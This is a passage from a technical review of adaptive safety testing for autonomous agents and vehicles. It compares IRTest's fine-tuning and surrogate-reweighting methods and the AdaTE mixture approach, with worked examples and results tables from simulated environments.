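IRTest uses none of these three remedies to protect what the network learned from the surrogate agent. It only limits each round to two epochs, so that the weights cannot move far at once. Yang and colleagues call this simple yet effective, but they did not vary the number of epochs or try any of the remedies. The small changes can also add up. The training set grows by 5,000 results each round, reaching 150,000 in round 30, so at two epochs per round the network trains on 4.65 million examples in total, counting repeats.

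### How well the remedies work

The closest parallel to adaptive testing comes from robotics. Karli and Fitzgerald (2026), in *RECALL*, fine-tuned a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. They collected new demonstrations from moments at which a separate model predicted that the robot would need help, much as an adaptive tester concentrates on scenarios with high scores. Before fine-tuning, the robot succeeded in 59.8% of attempts at ten simulated tasks. The new demonstrations covered five of these tasks:

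| Fine-tuning method | All ten tasks | Five tasks with new data | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| New data only, much smaller steps | 62.8% | 34.4% | 91.2% |
| New data only, smaller steps and EWC | 61.4% | 32.0% | 90.8% |
| New data and replay of all old data | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |

Training on difficult moments alone ruined performance even on the tasks those moments came from, probably because the new demonstrations left out the easy parts of each task. Smaller steps, which resemble IRTest's limit on epochs, prevented most of the damage but improved little on the original 59.8%. Adding EWC to the smaller steps brought no further benefit, and only replay produced a clear gain.

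Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found much the same pattern in a different kind of network. Smaller steps reduced forgetting but took proportionally more training to learn the new material, while replay allowed fast learning with almost no forgetting. Replay worked less well in networks with little spare capacity, because they could absorb new information only by overwriting old information. Nobody has measured whether IRTest's small network is close to its capacity.

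Regularisation can do almost nothing to prevent forgetting when old and new data share the same outputs. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on handwritten digits, a few digits at a time. When the networks then had to choose among all ten digits, EWC reached an accuracy of 19.8%, compared with 19.3% for training with no protection against forgetting. Replay with only 200 stored examples reached 71.1%. IRTest's surrogate also uses a single output for old and new data, but its situation is milder because every update includes both failures and passes, whereas the old digits never reappeared in the digit experiment.

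Parameter isolation did best in a simulated cooking game. In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025) trained teams of agents in one kitchen after another and measured how much soup they could still deliver in all of them. A score of 1 is the best possible result for a single agent. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.05, a replay method 1.17, a version of EWC that gradually discounts old penalties 1.61, and the isolation method PackNet 1.75. Ordinary EWC did well over ten kitchens but fell to 0.23 over a hundred, because its penalties accumulated until the network could hardly learn. The replay method used stored examples only to block harmful updates, rather than training on them directly, which may be why it did worse than replay in the other studies.

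PackNet's result is hard to transfer to a surrogate. Tomilin and colleagues told the network which kitchen it was in, whereas a surrogate's old and new data describe the same scenarios and differ only in the agent. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that isolating weights also uses up a fixed supply of them. Isolation can slow learning too. On ten simulated robot tasks in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PackNet forgot nothing but learned new tasks somewhat more slowly than a network trained from scratch.

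Replay therefore looks like the best choice for a surrogate, and the tester already has the old data. But the old labels describe the wrong agent, so replay would also preserve the surrogate's mistakes. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) reports that a large store of old examples also slows new learning. A tester could start with many old examples and phase them out as real results accumulate, but nobody seems to have tried this with IRTest.

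IRTest's random tests partly serve the same purpose, because they keep reintroducing ordinary scenarios with labels from the right agent. Without random tests, the walking robot's surrogate improved early and then got worse. The same happened in the chase game at a recall of 0.5, where precision rose from 0.062 to 0.085 in the first 25,000 tests and fell to 0.068 by the end. When a fifth of the tests were random, precision reached 0.117.

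### The three environments

Yang and colleagues tested fine-tuning in three simulated environments:

- PredatorPrey is the chase game. The agent under test controls the predators, and it fails if they do not catch the prey within 50 time steps.
- CoopNavi is the landmark game. The agent fails if its players collide or do not reach their landmarks within 50 steps.
- BipedalWalker is the walking robot. It crosses a fixed sequence of pits, stumps and grass whose lengths vary, for up to 300 steps, and it fails if it falls. By this definition, a robot that stopped halfway without falling would pass.

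Few real testers would have time to run the 200,000 extra tests that the researchers used to score the surrogate. At thirty seconds per run, these tests alone would take the taxi company 69 days.

### How much the surrogate improved

These are the results with a fifth of the tests drawn at random and a threshold of 0.5:

| | PredatorPrey | CoopNavi | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision before testing | 0.081 | 0.119 | 0.182 |
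| After 25,000 tests | 0.115 | 0.405 | 0.225 |
| After 150,000 tests | 0.156 | 0.592 | 0.267 |
| Surrogate pre-trained on the agent under test | 0.151 | 0.668 | 0.214 |
| Precision at the threshold, before and after | 0.058 → 0.248 | 0.137 → 0.639 | 0.172 → 0.353 |
| Recall at the threshold, before and after | 0.555 → 0.240 | 0.368 → 0.514 | 0.411 → 0.270 |
| Precision at a recall of 0.5, before and after | 0.062 → 0.117 | 0.115 → 0.653 | 0.151 → 0.209 |

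Average precision rose in all three environments, and roughly half of the gain came in the first 25,000 tests. The score expected by chance equals the agent's failure rate, which Yang and colleagues do not state. However, the failure rate cannot exceed precision divided by recall at any threshold, so their figures imply that it is at most 3.3% in PredatorPrey, 7.9% in CoopNavi and 10.3% in BipedalWalker. The final score in PredatorPrey is at least 4.7 times the chance level, even though it looks low, compared with at least 2.6 times in BipedalWalker.

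The surrogates pre-trained on the agent under test show how much could be gained from data about that agent. In CoopNavi, such a surrogate scored 0.668, while the one trained on the surrogate agent scored only 0.119, so fine-tuning had a large error to correct. In BipedalWalker, the surrogate pre-trained on the agent under test scored only 0.214. The rise to 0.267 must therefore have another cause as well, perhaps the concentration of tests on difficult terrain.

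### Why precision rose while recall fell

In PredatorPrey, the surrogate had four times its original precision after testing, but less than half its original recall. For every 1,000 failures in the scoring set, it flagged about 9,550 scenarios before testing, of which 555 were failures. Afterwards it flagged about 970, of which 240 were failures, so the critical set shrank to about a tenth of its original size.

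Part of the rise in precision comes from a better ranking. With recall held at 0.5, precision almost doubled, from 0.062 to 0.117. The rest comes from the threshold, which stayed at 0.5 but became stricter in effect.

Balancing can explain this change. With balanced training, a scenario scores 0.5 when its failure probability equals the average failure rate in the training data. In the pre-training data, this average is the surrogate agent's failure rate, say 3%. The tests used for fine-tuning fail much more often because IRTest selects scenarios that are likely to fail. The surrogate's precision during testing suggests that roughly 15% of the tests in PredatorPrey failed. A scenario with a true failure probability of 10% would then score 0.78 before fine-tuning and 0.39 afterwards, so it would drop out of the critical set even though it is no safer. This calculation assumes that fine-tuning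 also uses balanced batches, as the paper's description suggests. Without them, the score would fall further, to 0.10.

The fine-tuned network could still recognise these failures. In a run with a threshold of 0.3 and 5% random tests, the final surrogate had a precision of 0.080 and a recall of 0.705, both better than the original surrogate's at a threshold of 0.5. In CoopNavi, the ranking improved so much that recall rose despite the stricter threshold.

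The drop in recall means that 76% of the failures in PredatorPrey ended up outside the critical set, where only random tests could find them. Lowering the threshold as the tests' failure rate rises would keep more failures in the set.

### Missing comparisons

The scores before testing show how a surrogate without any updates would have done, so the experiments support the claim that fine-tuning improves the surrogate. Yang and colleagues compared fine-tuning only with random testing and IRTest's own reweighting method, which did better after 10,000 tests. They did not test other adaptive methods, such as those based on Gaussian processes or genetic algorithms.

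They also did not train a new network from scratch on the same test results, so it is unclear how much the pre-training still contributed after 150,000 tests, and it could even have done harm. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) showed that networks trained first on half of a dataset and then on all of it often do worse on new examples than networks trained on everything from the start. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024), this effect was much larger for an image-recognition network than for a simple network like IRTest's on an easier task. The surrogates pre-trained on the agent under test do not show whether pre-training helped or hurt, because they learned from different data.

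The direction of the effect is fairly certain even with only one reported run per setting, because average precision rose in all 26 combinations of environment, exploration share and threshold. However, the runs in each environment started from the same network, so they are not fully independent. The recommended settings may look slightly better than they are, because the researchers chose and scored them on the same 200,000 scenarios.

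## Updating by reweighting a library of surrogates

Fine-tuning changes every weight in the surrogate's network, so a tester with few results may end up fitting the network to chance. Reweighting leaves the networks as they are. The tester trains several surrogates beforehand, each on the results of a different surrogate agent, and uses the new test results only to decide how much each surrogate counts in a combined prediction:

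f_α(s) = α₁ f₁(s) + α₂ f₂(s) + … + α_J f_J(s)

The mixing coefficients α₁ to α_J are nonnegative and sum to one, so the last follows from the other J − 1. With three surrogates, the tester fits only two numbers, while fine-tuning one of IRTest's networks for the team games changes about 213,000 parameters.

### Two surrogates

Suppose the taxi company has trained one surrogate on an aggressive open-source driving program and another on a cautious one. It then needs only one number, the coefficient α of the first surrogate, because the second gets 1 − α. Assume for now that the company knows the car's true failure probability in three scenarios:

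| Scenario | Car | First surrogate | Second surrogate | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.54 |

The best mixture minimises the sum of squared differences between the targets t(s), here the car's failure probabilities, and the mixed predictions:

Σ [t(s) − α f₁(s) − (1 − α) f₂(s)]²

With d(s) = f₁(s) − f₂(s) and r(s) = t(s) − f₂(s), each bracket becomes r(s) − α d(s). Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

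α = Σ d(s) r(s) / Σ d(s)²

If α is below 0 or above 1, the company uses the nearer of those two limits. In the example, d is (0.6, −0.2, 0.4) and r is (0.5, −0.3, 0.3), so α = 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86. The mixture's squared errors sum to 0.019, compared with 0.030 for the first surrogate alone and 0.43 for the second alone.

In scenario B, both surrogates overestimate the danger, so the mixture does too, because it always lies between the lowest and the highest prediction in the library. Without the two constraints, the best coefficients would be 0.95 and −0.22, giving almost perfect predictions of 0.78, 0.10 and 0.52. *An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) describes a method that allows such negative weights. But negative weights can produce impossible predictions. If the first surrogate predicts 0.1 in a new scenario and the second predicts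 0.9, the coefficients above give a failure probability of about −0.1.

In practice, the company sees only passes and failures. Using 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass as targets in the same formula gives the right α on average but adds noise. If the two surrogates' predictions differ by 0.4 and the car fails in about 30% of runs, a hundred tests estimate α with a standard error of about 0.11. If the predictions differ by only 0.05, the same accuracy takes 6,400 tests. Scenarios in which the surrogates agree give no information about α.

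### Stacking and Bayesian averaging

With J surrogates and a set D of tested scenarios, the tester solves

minimise ½ Σ [t(s) − Σ α_j f_j(s)]², where the outer sum runs over all s in D,

subject to Σ α_j = 1 and α_j ≥ 0 for every j

This is a quadratic programme, meaning it minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. The function is bowl-shaped, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Solving the programme takes very little compute because the test results enter only through a few sums of products, however many tests there are.

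Statisticians call this way of combining models stacking. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) traces it to Wolpert (1992) and Breiman (1996), and compares it with Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it is the true one.

Suppose the car fails in 40 of 100 similar runs, and one surrogate predicts a failure probability of 0.2 and the other 0.7. These results are about 6,200 times as likely under the first surrogate as under the second. If both start out equally plausible, Bayesian averaging gives the first nearly all the weight and predicts about 0.2. Stacking gives the surrogates weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and predicts 0.4.

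Bayesian averaging is the right method if one of the models is true. Yao and colleagues explain that if none is true, averaging settles on the single closest model as data accumulate, while stacking approaches the best mixture of the models. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) recommends stacking for the same reason when a language model has written the candidate models. A tester's library will rarely contain an exact copy of the agent under test, so stacking suits it better.

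Stacking usually scores each model on data held out from its training, because a model that overfits its training data would otherwise get too much weight. If the surrogates in the library were trained only on other agents, all data from the agent under test are already held out.

### AdaTE

In 2022, Yang and colleagues generated driving tests from several surrogates mixed in fixed proportions. They fitted regression coefficients only after testing, to make the estimated crash rate more precise. This reduced the number of tests needed roughly tenfold. In 2024, Yang and colleagues presented AdaTE (adaptive testing environment), which learns the mixing coefficients during testing and uses them to generate further tests.

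The experiments simulate overtaking. A slow vehicle leads, a second vehicle follows it, and the automated vehicle under test comes up behind to pass both. The second vehicle may pull out to overtake the leader, and the automated vehicle may then run into it. A run lasts up to 20 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, and describing it takes more than 1,400 numbers. AdaTE avoids most of this complexity by predicting the probability of a crash from a single moment. Each surrogate takes as input five numbers for the current speeds and distances, plus the next accelerations of the two other vehicles.

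The surrogates come from three driver models with a normal, an aggressive and a conservative style. AdaTE learns the coefficients as follows.

1. It gives all three surrogates a coefficient of 1/3.
2. It starts a run in a moment from which at least one surrogate considers a crash possible.
3. It chooses accelerations for the other two vehicles, preferring those that are common in real traffic and for which the mixture's prediction is far from the crash probability learned so far. A bonus favours accelerations it has seldom tried.
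4. After each step, it updates a table of crash probabilities for the vehicle under test. This table supplies the targets t(s).
5. After each run, it solves the quadratic programme for the visited moments. It stops when the coefficients hardly change from one group of ten runs to the next.

Yang and colleagues tested three automated vehicles. Vehicle I used the same formula and settings as the normal driver model. Vehicle II used this formula with different settings, and Vehicle III was an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). The table shows the learned coefficients and the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

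| | Vehicle I | Vehicle II | Vehicle III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of the normal model | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Coefficient of the aggressive model | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Coefficient of the conservative model | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Tests spent learning the coefficients | 38,000 | 49,000 | 35,000 |
| Tests needed in ordinary traffic | 123 million | 70 million | 157 million |
| Tests needed with an equal mixture | 4.46 million | 1.94 million | 5.74 million |
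| Tests needed with learned coefficients | 2.78 million | 1.52 million | 3.67 million |
| Saving against the equal mixture | 38% | 22% | 36% |

Learning the coefficients saved many times more tests than it used, even for Vehicle II, where 49,000 tests saved about 420,000. But most of the reduction came from having a library at all. The equal mixture cut the number of tests by a factor of 27 to 36, and the learned coefficients cut it by a further factor of 1.3 to 1.6.

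For Vehicle I, the correct coefficients were 1, 0 and 0, and AdaTE came close to them. No model in the library exactly matches Vehicle II or III, so they have no known correct coefficients. Vehicle III is the most encouraging case because it learned to drive in a completely different way from all three models, yet its saving was almost as large as Vehicle I's. Vehicle II had the smallest saving, perhaps because the equal mixture already suited it better than it suited the other two vehicles.

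The coefficients do not show how well a mixture fits, since they add up to one even if every surrogate is badly wrong. Yang and colleagues do not report how large the gap was after fitting. They report one set of coefficients per vehicle, and the test counts are averages over 100 reshufflings of the results, so it is unclear how much the savings would vary if the learning were repeated.

### How IRTest updates its coefficients

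IRTest applies the same quadratic programme to neural networks. In each of its three environments, Yang and colleagues trained three surrogates on different agents and gave each an initial coefficient of 1/3. IRTest chooses tests with the same rule as before, using the mixture's predictions. After every 5,000 tests, it updates the coefficients in four steps.

1. It fine-tunes a copy of each surrogate for two epochs on all results so far. The originals stay unchanged.
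2. It mixes the predictions of the fine-tuned copies, using the old coefficients. These mixed predictions are the targets.
3. It solves the quadratic programme to find the mixture of the original surrogates that comes closest to the targets in the tested scenarios.
4. It uses this mixture to choose the next 5,000 tests, and continues training the same copies in the next round.

Suppose a car fails with probability 0.9 in a certain kind of cut-in, and two surrogates predict 0.9 and 0.3, each with a coefficient of 0.5. Fine-tuning leaves the copy of the first at 0.9 and moves the copy of the second to 0.5, so the target is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. To match this target with the original predictions, the first surrogate's coefficient must rise to 0.67. If the second copy moves to 0.7 in the next round, the target becomes 0.83 and the coefficient 0.89. The coefficients therefore approach the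 right values in steps. If fine-tuning did not change the copies, the old coefficients would fit the targets exactly and would never change.

IRTest's reweighting therefore still depends on fine-tuning, although its purpose is to avoid fine-tuning a large network on little data. It also requires three times as much training, because there are three copies. The quadratic programme can reduce the effect of the copies' errors, since it lets them change only two numbers. However, IRTest evaluates the copies on the same scenarios it trained them on, so any results they have memorised affect the targets. Stacking avoids this by using predictions for unseen data.

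Yang and colleagues do not explain why they don't use the passes and failures directly as targets. One advantage of their choice is that the copies' scores are on a similar scale to the originals'. Because balanced training inflates all the scores, targets of 0 and 1 would tend to favour the surrogate with the lowest scores, even if another ranked the scenarios better.

### Importance weights in the training

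The scales match only if the copies learn from data with the same make-up as the original training data. IRTest therefore weights each result's training error by the importance weight p(s)/q(s). Because it also balances failures and passes, it multiplies the weight of each failure by the failure rate among its tests divided by the failure rate in everyday use. It corrects the weights of passes the same way, using pass rates.

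Suppose 5% of tests are random, the critical set contains 1% of everyday scenarios, the agent fails in 20% of these, and they account for half of all its failures. The weights are then:

| | Failure | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the critical set | 0.50 | 0.009 |
| Outside the critical set | 951 | 16 |

In 5,000 tests, the tester would see about 950 failures inside the critical set and, on average, half a failure outside it. A single failure outside would count twice as much as all the others together. This weighting is correct on average, because half of the agent's failures lie outside the set, but the training in any one round depends heavily on whether such a failure appears.

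Calculating the weights also requires numbers the tester does not have, such as the agent's failure rate in everyday use. Yang and colleagues estimate these from separate test data on the surrogate agents, which works only if the agent under test fails about as often as the surrogates do.

The table shows the results after 150,000 tests with Yang and colleagues' recommended settings, 5% random tests and a threshold of 0.5:

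| | PredatorPrey | CoopNavi | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision of the equal mixture | 0.129 | 0.468 | 0.195 |
| Reweighted, without importance weights | 0.137 | 0.509 | 0.222 |
| Reweighted, with importance weights | 0.151 | 0.658 | 0.223 |
| Second surrogate alone | 0.151 | 0.668 | 0.214 |
| Coefficient of the second surrogate, without importance weights | 0.532 | 0.447 | 0.585 |
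| Coefficient of the second surrogate, with importance weights | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.925 |
| Recall with importance weights, before and after | 0.642 → 0.714 | 0.623 → 0.804 | 0.418 → 0.608 |

Yang and colleagues trained the second surrogate on the agent under test itself, so they expected coefficients of 0, 1 and 0. IRTest came close to these values in all three environments when it used importance weights, but the second surrogate's coefficient stayed near one half without them. A likely reason is that unweighted training changes the scale of the surrogates' scores, so even the right surrogate no longer matches the target.

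The full results for importance weights are mixed, although Yang and colleagues conclude that the weights generally help. They tried five combinations of random share and threshold in each environment. With importance weights, the final average precision was higher in eight of the 15 cases, equal in one and lower in six, including four of the five for the walking robot. In CoopNavi with a threshold of 0.1, the weighted version fell from 0.468 to 0.429 in the first 25,000 tests, leaving it worse than the equal mixture it had started from.

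The walking robot results also show that the expected coefficients are not always the best. The second surrogate alone scored 0.214, while several mixtures that gave it a coefficient of about 0.6 scored 0.225. The other two surrogates apparently corrected some of its errors.

Recall rose in all three environments, whereas fine-tuning had lowered it in two of them. The original surrogates keep their scale, so a threshold of 0.5 doesn't become stricter as failures accumulate in the test results. But precision at that threshold barely rose in PredatorPrey, fell slightly in CoopNavi, and fell more for the walking robot, from 0.205 to 0.176.

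### Does the library cover the agent's failures?

These experiments show that IRTest can recognise the right surrogate when the library contains it. A real tester will not have that surrogate, because training it would take hundreds of thousands of labelled runs of the car being tested. If the taxi company had that many results, it would have little need for a library.

The second surrogate also improved the starting point. In CoopNavi, the first and third surrogates scored 0.119 and 0.306 alone, but the equal mixture of all three scored 0.468. IRTest's advantage over fine-tuning after 10,000 tests has the same weakness, because only IRTest had access to the second surrogate. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the experiment without it, but they warn that the library must contain at least one good surrogate or allow a good mixture.

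AdaTE's library had no exact match for two of the vehicles, but the proof that its learned table of crash probabilities converges to the true values does assume some coverage. For every moment from which the vehicle can crash, at least one surrogate must give a crash probability above zero. Where every surrogate gives zero, AdaTE does not learn, so the table entry stays at zero. Yang and colleagues advise testers to choose diverse surrogates, and they show that relying on a single conservative driver model made the estimated crash rate of Vehicle I wrong.

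Even this assumption does not guarantee a good mixture. If the surrogates predict crash probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05 for a cut-in and the car crashes in 40% of runs, the library satisfies the assumption, but no mixture can predict more than 0.05. A mixture can also fail when each scenario has a surrogate that predicts it perfectly. Suppose the first surrogate predicts a crash probability of 0.9 for close cut-ins and 0.1 for sudden stops, and the second predicts the reverse. If the car crashes with probability 0.9 in both scenarios, the best mixture predicts only 0.5 for each, because it must use the same coefficients in every scenario.

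Hidden modes can be easier to handle. The failure probability of the taxi company's two-mode car is a mixture of the failure probabilities in each mode, so a library with one accurate surrogate for each mode would fit the car exactly. If the car later entered one mode more often, the company would only have to change the coefficients. But if the car's mode depends on the traffic, no fixed coefficients will fit.

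### Evidence from agents outside the library

*Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the car under test is a mixture of four driver models. Under this assumption, the method can choose as few as five scenarios in advance and bound the error in the estimated crash rate. For a given set of scenarios, the largest error over all mixtures occurs at one of the four models, so the method only needs to check those four.

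With ten simulated cut-ins, the guaranteed maximum error was 0.000149. Li and colleagues tested this maximum on 1,000 artificial cars that were mixtures of the four models, and every error was below it. They then tested three cars from outside the library. These cars used the same formula as the library models but different settings, yet their average errors were 1.3 to 4 times the guaranteed maximum, or 20% to 31% of the true crash rates. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues chose the scenarios somewhat differently in the two experiments. They acknowledge that it is hard to express a real car as a mixture of driver models.

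Research on language models suggests which differences matter most. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, predicted a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a tenth of the questions, using a library of results from 30 other models. They used a more flexible regression than a mixture. The table shows the typical error in points for their best method and for simply averaging the answers to random questions:

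| Models under test | Library method | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the library | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| From a developer not represented in the library | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Top 30%, with a library from the weaker half | 11.4 | 3.8 |

A new developer did almost no harm, but a clear difference in ability made using the library worse than not using it. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found the same weakness in all 11 methods they examined in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, and concluded that such prediction fails "just when it is most needed", on new models of unknown ability. If this carries over to driving, who wrote the programs in the taxi company's library matters less than whether they drive about as well as the new car. Open-source programs may well drive worse than a car that is ready for sale.

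Zhang and colleagues also propose a safeguard that corrects the library's predictions by their average error on the random questions. In the experiments of Bowyer and colleagues, its error was 3.6 points for the stronger models, slightly lower than with random questions alone. For models similar to those in the library, its error was 3.0 points, compared with 1.9 for the best method, so the safeguard reduces accuracy when the library is a good match.

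### Adding a surrogate for the agent itself

A library can also grow during testing. *Practical Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization* (2018) presents a method for finding a system's best settings using models from earlier tasks, which stay fixed, and a new model trained only on results from the current task. If the taxi company added a surrogate this way, it could learn to predict crashes that the others miss, once random tests had revealed them.

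The method also weights each model by how well it ranks the results, rather than by its squared error. For surrogates trained on balanced batches, this would avoid the problem of scale. But the method uses Gaussian processes, so a tester with 60 variables per scenario would have to adapt it to neural networks.

IRTest already trains networks suitable for this purpose, since its fine-tuned copies learn from the agent under test. It currently uses them only to calculate the targets. If the library is poor, Yang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the surrogates before fitting the coefficients, but they report no experiment that does so.

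## How the test budget decides between the methods

IRTest fine-tunes when tests are plentiful and reweights when they are scarce. Yang and colleagues base this choice on the number of parameters each method has to fit, which in the team games is about 213,000 for fine-tuning and two for reweighting. Their argument has three premises:

1. A network with many free parameters needs many test results.
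2. A few parameters settle after a few results.
3. A mixture of fixed surrogates cannot express an agent unlike anything in the library, however many results come in. A fine-tuned network can learn what the library lacks.

It follows that testers with small budgets should reweight and testers with large budgets should fine-tune.

More tests do little to help when the library is a poor match, as the language-model experiments of Zhang and colleagues confirm. The table compares a regression fitted to a library of other models with simply averaging the answers to random questions. The figures are average errors in points over 19 benchmarks:

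| Questions answered | Similar models: average | Similar models: library | Stronger models: average | Stronger models: library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 12.1 |
| 200 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 11.1 |

For models stronger than every model in the library, quadrupling the number of answers cut the simple average's error by more than half but the library method's error by less than a fifth.

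A tester may also be able to identify the right library member quickly. *Anchor Points* (2023) reports that ten random questions are almost enough to find the library model whose answers most resemble those of a new model. But language models get many questions wrong, whereas the agent in PredatorPrey fails in at most 3.3% of everyday scenarios. Ten random scenarios would usually contain no failure, and the tester would learn little from ten passes about which surrogate is right. Targeted tests are more informative, because about 9 in 100 scenarios that the equal mixture flags in PredatorPrey end in failure.

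### After 10,000 tests

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods after 10,000 tests, when each had gone through two updates. The table adds the scores from before testing. All figures are average precision:

| | PredatorPrey | CoopNavi | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First surrogate, before testing | 0.081 | 0.119 | 0.182 |
| First surrogate, fine-tuned | 0.104 | 0.213 | 0.208 |
| Equal mixture, before testing | 0.129 | 0.468 | 0.195 |
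| Mixture, reweighted | 0.146 | 0.541 | 0.223 |

Reweighting scored 40% higher than fine-tuning in PredatorPrey, 154% higher in CoopNavi and 7% higher in BipedalWalker. Yang and colleagues do not state the settings for this comparison, but they probably used those from their main experiments, with a threshold of 0.5, and an exploration share of 0.2 for fine-tuning and 0.05 for reweighting.

In PredatorPrey and CoopNavi, however, the equal mixture beat the fine-tuned network before any testing. It accounts for about 60% of reweighting's lead in PredatorPrey and 78% in CoopNavi, so most of the advantage in these two games came from having a library, and the rest came from adaptation. BipedalWalker was the only case where the equal mixture started behind the fine-tuned network and overtook it through reweighting.

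Fine-tuning also helped more than expected for a method with only one test result for every 21 weights. It raised average precision by 0.023 in PredatorPrey and 0.094 in CoopNavi, compared with 0.017 and 0.073 for reweighting. A pre-trained network can already predict fairly well which scenarios are dangerous, so fine-tuning does not have to learn every weight from the new results.

The mixtures had less room to improve, and their coefficients settled sooner. After 10,000 tests, reweighting had achieved 77% of its eventual gain in PredatorPrey, 38% in CoopNavi and all of it in BipedalWalker. Fine-tuning had achieved between 20% and 31% of its eventual gain. So the premise about few parameters holds, but it explains only a small part of the difference in scores.

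In CoopNavi, the choice of starting network mattered more than running 10,000 tests. Fine-tuning the first surrogate with those tests reached 0.213, while the third surrogate scored 0.306 without any tests. Both surrogates had learned from agents other than the one under test, so a real tester could have started with either.

A real tester would not have the second surrogate, which learned from the agent under test. A fairer comparison would leave it out and let fine-tuning use the remaining surrogates too. The mixture of fine-tuned copies that supplies IRTest's targets might outperform both methods, but Yang and colleagues do not report its average precision.

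In the AdaTE driving experiments, too, the library saved more tests than the learned coefficients did. In the AdaTE paper, Yang and colleagues suggest that equal coefficients may be the best choice when the tester knows nothing about the vehicle. Setting equal coefficients requires no tests, so an adaptive method should beat them before a tester adopts it.

### After 150,000 tests

With a large budget, the result depends on the environment and partly on the exploration share. All the scores below are average precision at a threshold of 0.5, and reweighting uses importance weights:

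| | PredatorPrey | CoopNavi | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, ε = 0.2 | 0.156 | 0.592 | 0.267 |
| Fine-tuning, ε = 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.583 | 0.259 |
| Reweighting, ε = 0.2 | 0.152 | 0.615 | 0.220 |
| Reweighting, ε = 0.05 | 0.151 | 0.658 | 0.223 |

When each method uses its recommended share (0.2 for fine-tuning and 0.05 for reweighting), fine-tuning leads narrowly in PredatorPrey and clearly in BipedalWalker, while reweighting leads in CoopNavi. When both use 0.05, reweighting also leads in PredatorPrey. Each setting has only one reported run, so the differences in PredatorPrey may be due to chance.

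The BipedalWalker results fit the argument best. Between 25,000 and 150,000 tests, fine-tuning at its recommended settings rose from 0.225 to 0.267, while reweighting slipped from 0.229 to 0.223. Further test results kept improving the network after the mixture had stopped benefiting from them.

CoopNavi seems to contradict the argument because the second surrogate distorts the comparison between fine-tuning and reweighting. If Yang and colleagues trained this surrogate the same way as the others, it had learned from 600,000 results of the agent under test, four times as many as fine-tuning collected. Without such a surrogate in the library, fine-tuning would probably have overtaken reweighting well before the end of testing.

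Average precision also hides a large difference in how many failures the tester finds. At the end of the runs with ε = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.5, the surrogates' precision implies these numbers:

| | PredatorPrey | CoopNavi | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100 tests, fine-tuning | 30 | 68 | 43 |
| Failures per 100 tests, reweighting | 8 | 38 | 17 |
| Share of all failures in the critical set, fine-tuning | 14% | 44% | 16% |
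| Share of all failures in the critical set, reweighting | 71% | 80% | 61% |

Fine-tuning finds more failures per test, but in a much smaller part of the scenario space. Much of this difference comes from the threshold, which effectively becomes stricter as fine-tuning proceeds. Yang and colleagues report that reweighting has the highest failure rate when the threshold is set to capture half of all failures.

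They also argue that recall matters more when tests are scarce, which is questionable for a very small budget. A taxi company with 100 tests can run only a tiny part of any critical set, so it mainly needs the surrogate to get the top hundred or so scenarios in its ranking right, which high recall does not guarantee.

### What counts as a small budget

IRTest's small-budget comparison uses 10,000 tests, which take three and a half days in a simulator at thirty seconds each. Physical tests are far more limited in number. Li and colleagues write that the budget for testing a car in the field is usually below 100 scenarios. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers typically evaluate a robot with fewer than 15 trials per task.

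If updates came every 5,000 tests, as in IRTest, a company with 300 track tests would never reach the first update. It would use the equal mixture throughout if it chose reweighting, or the first surrogate unchanged if it chose fine-tuning. In CoopNavi, the values for these two options are 0.468 and 0.119, respectively.

The company could update more often, but each update would use little data. In PredatorPrey, a hundred tests chosen with the equal mixture would produce about eight failures, which a network trained on balanced batches could memorise. IRTest's reweighting has part of the same problem because its targets depend on the fine-tuned copies.

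Frequent updates can still work with a hundred tests if the problem is simple enough. Liao and colleagues evaluated a physical robot arm on three tasks, including picking up a block and setting a cup upright. They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the table height and the camera position. In total, they recorded 2,331 trials of about a minute each, covering every scenario the arm could reach.

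They then replayed these records as if a tester had only 100 trials per task. They trained the surrogate on 30 random trials, used it to choose the next one, and retrained it on all the results so far, repeating the last two steps until the budget ran out. The surrogate had no library and no data from another robot. It usually needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to predict the arm's performance as accurately as a surrogate trained on 100 random trials.

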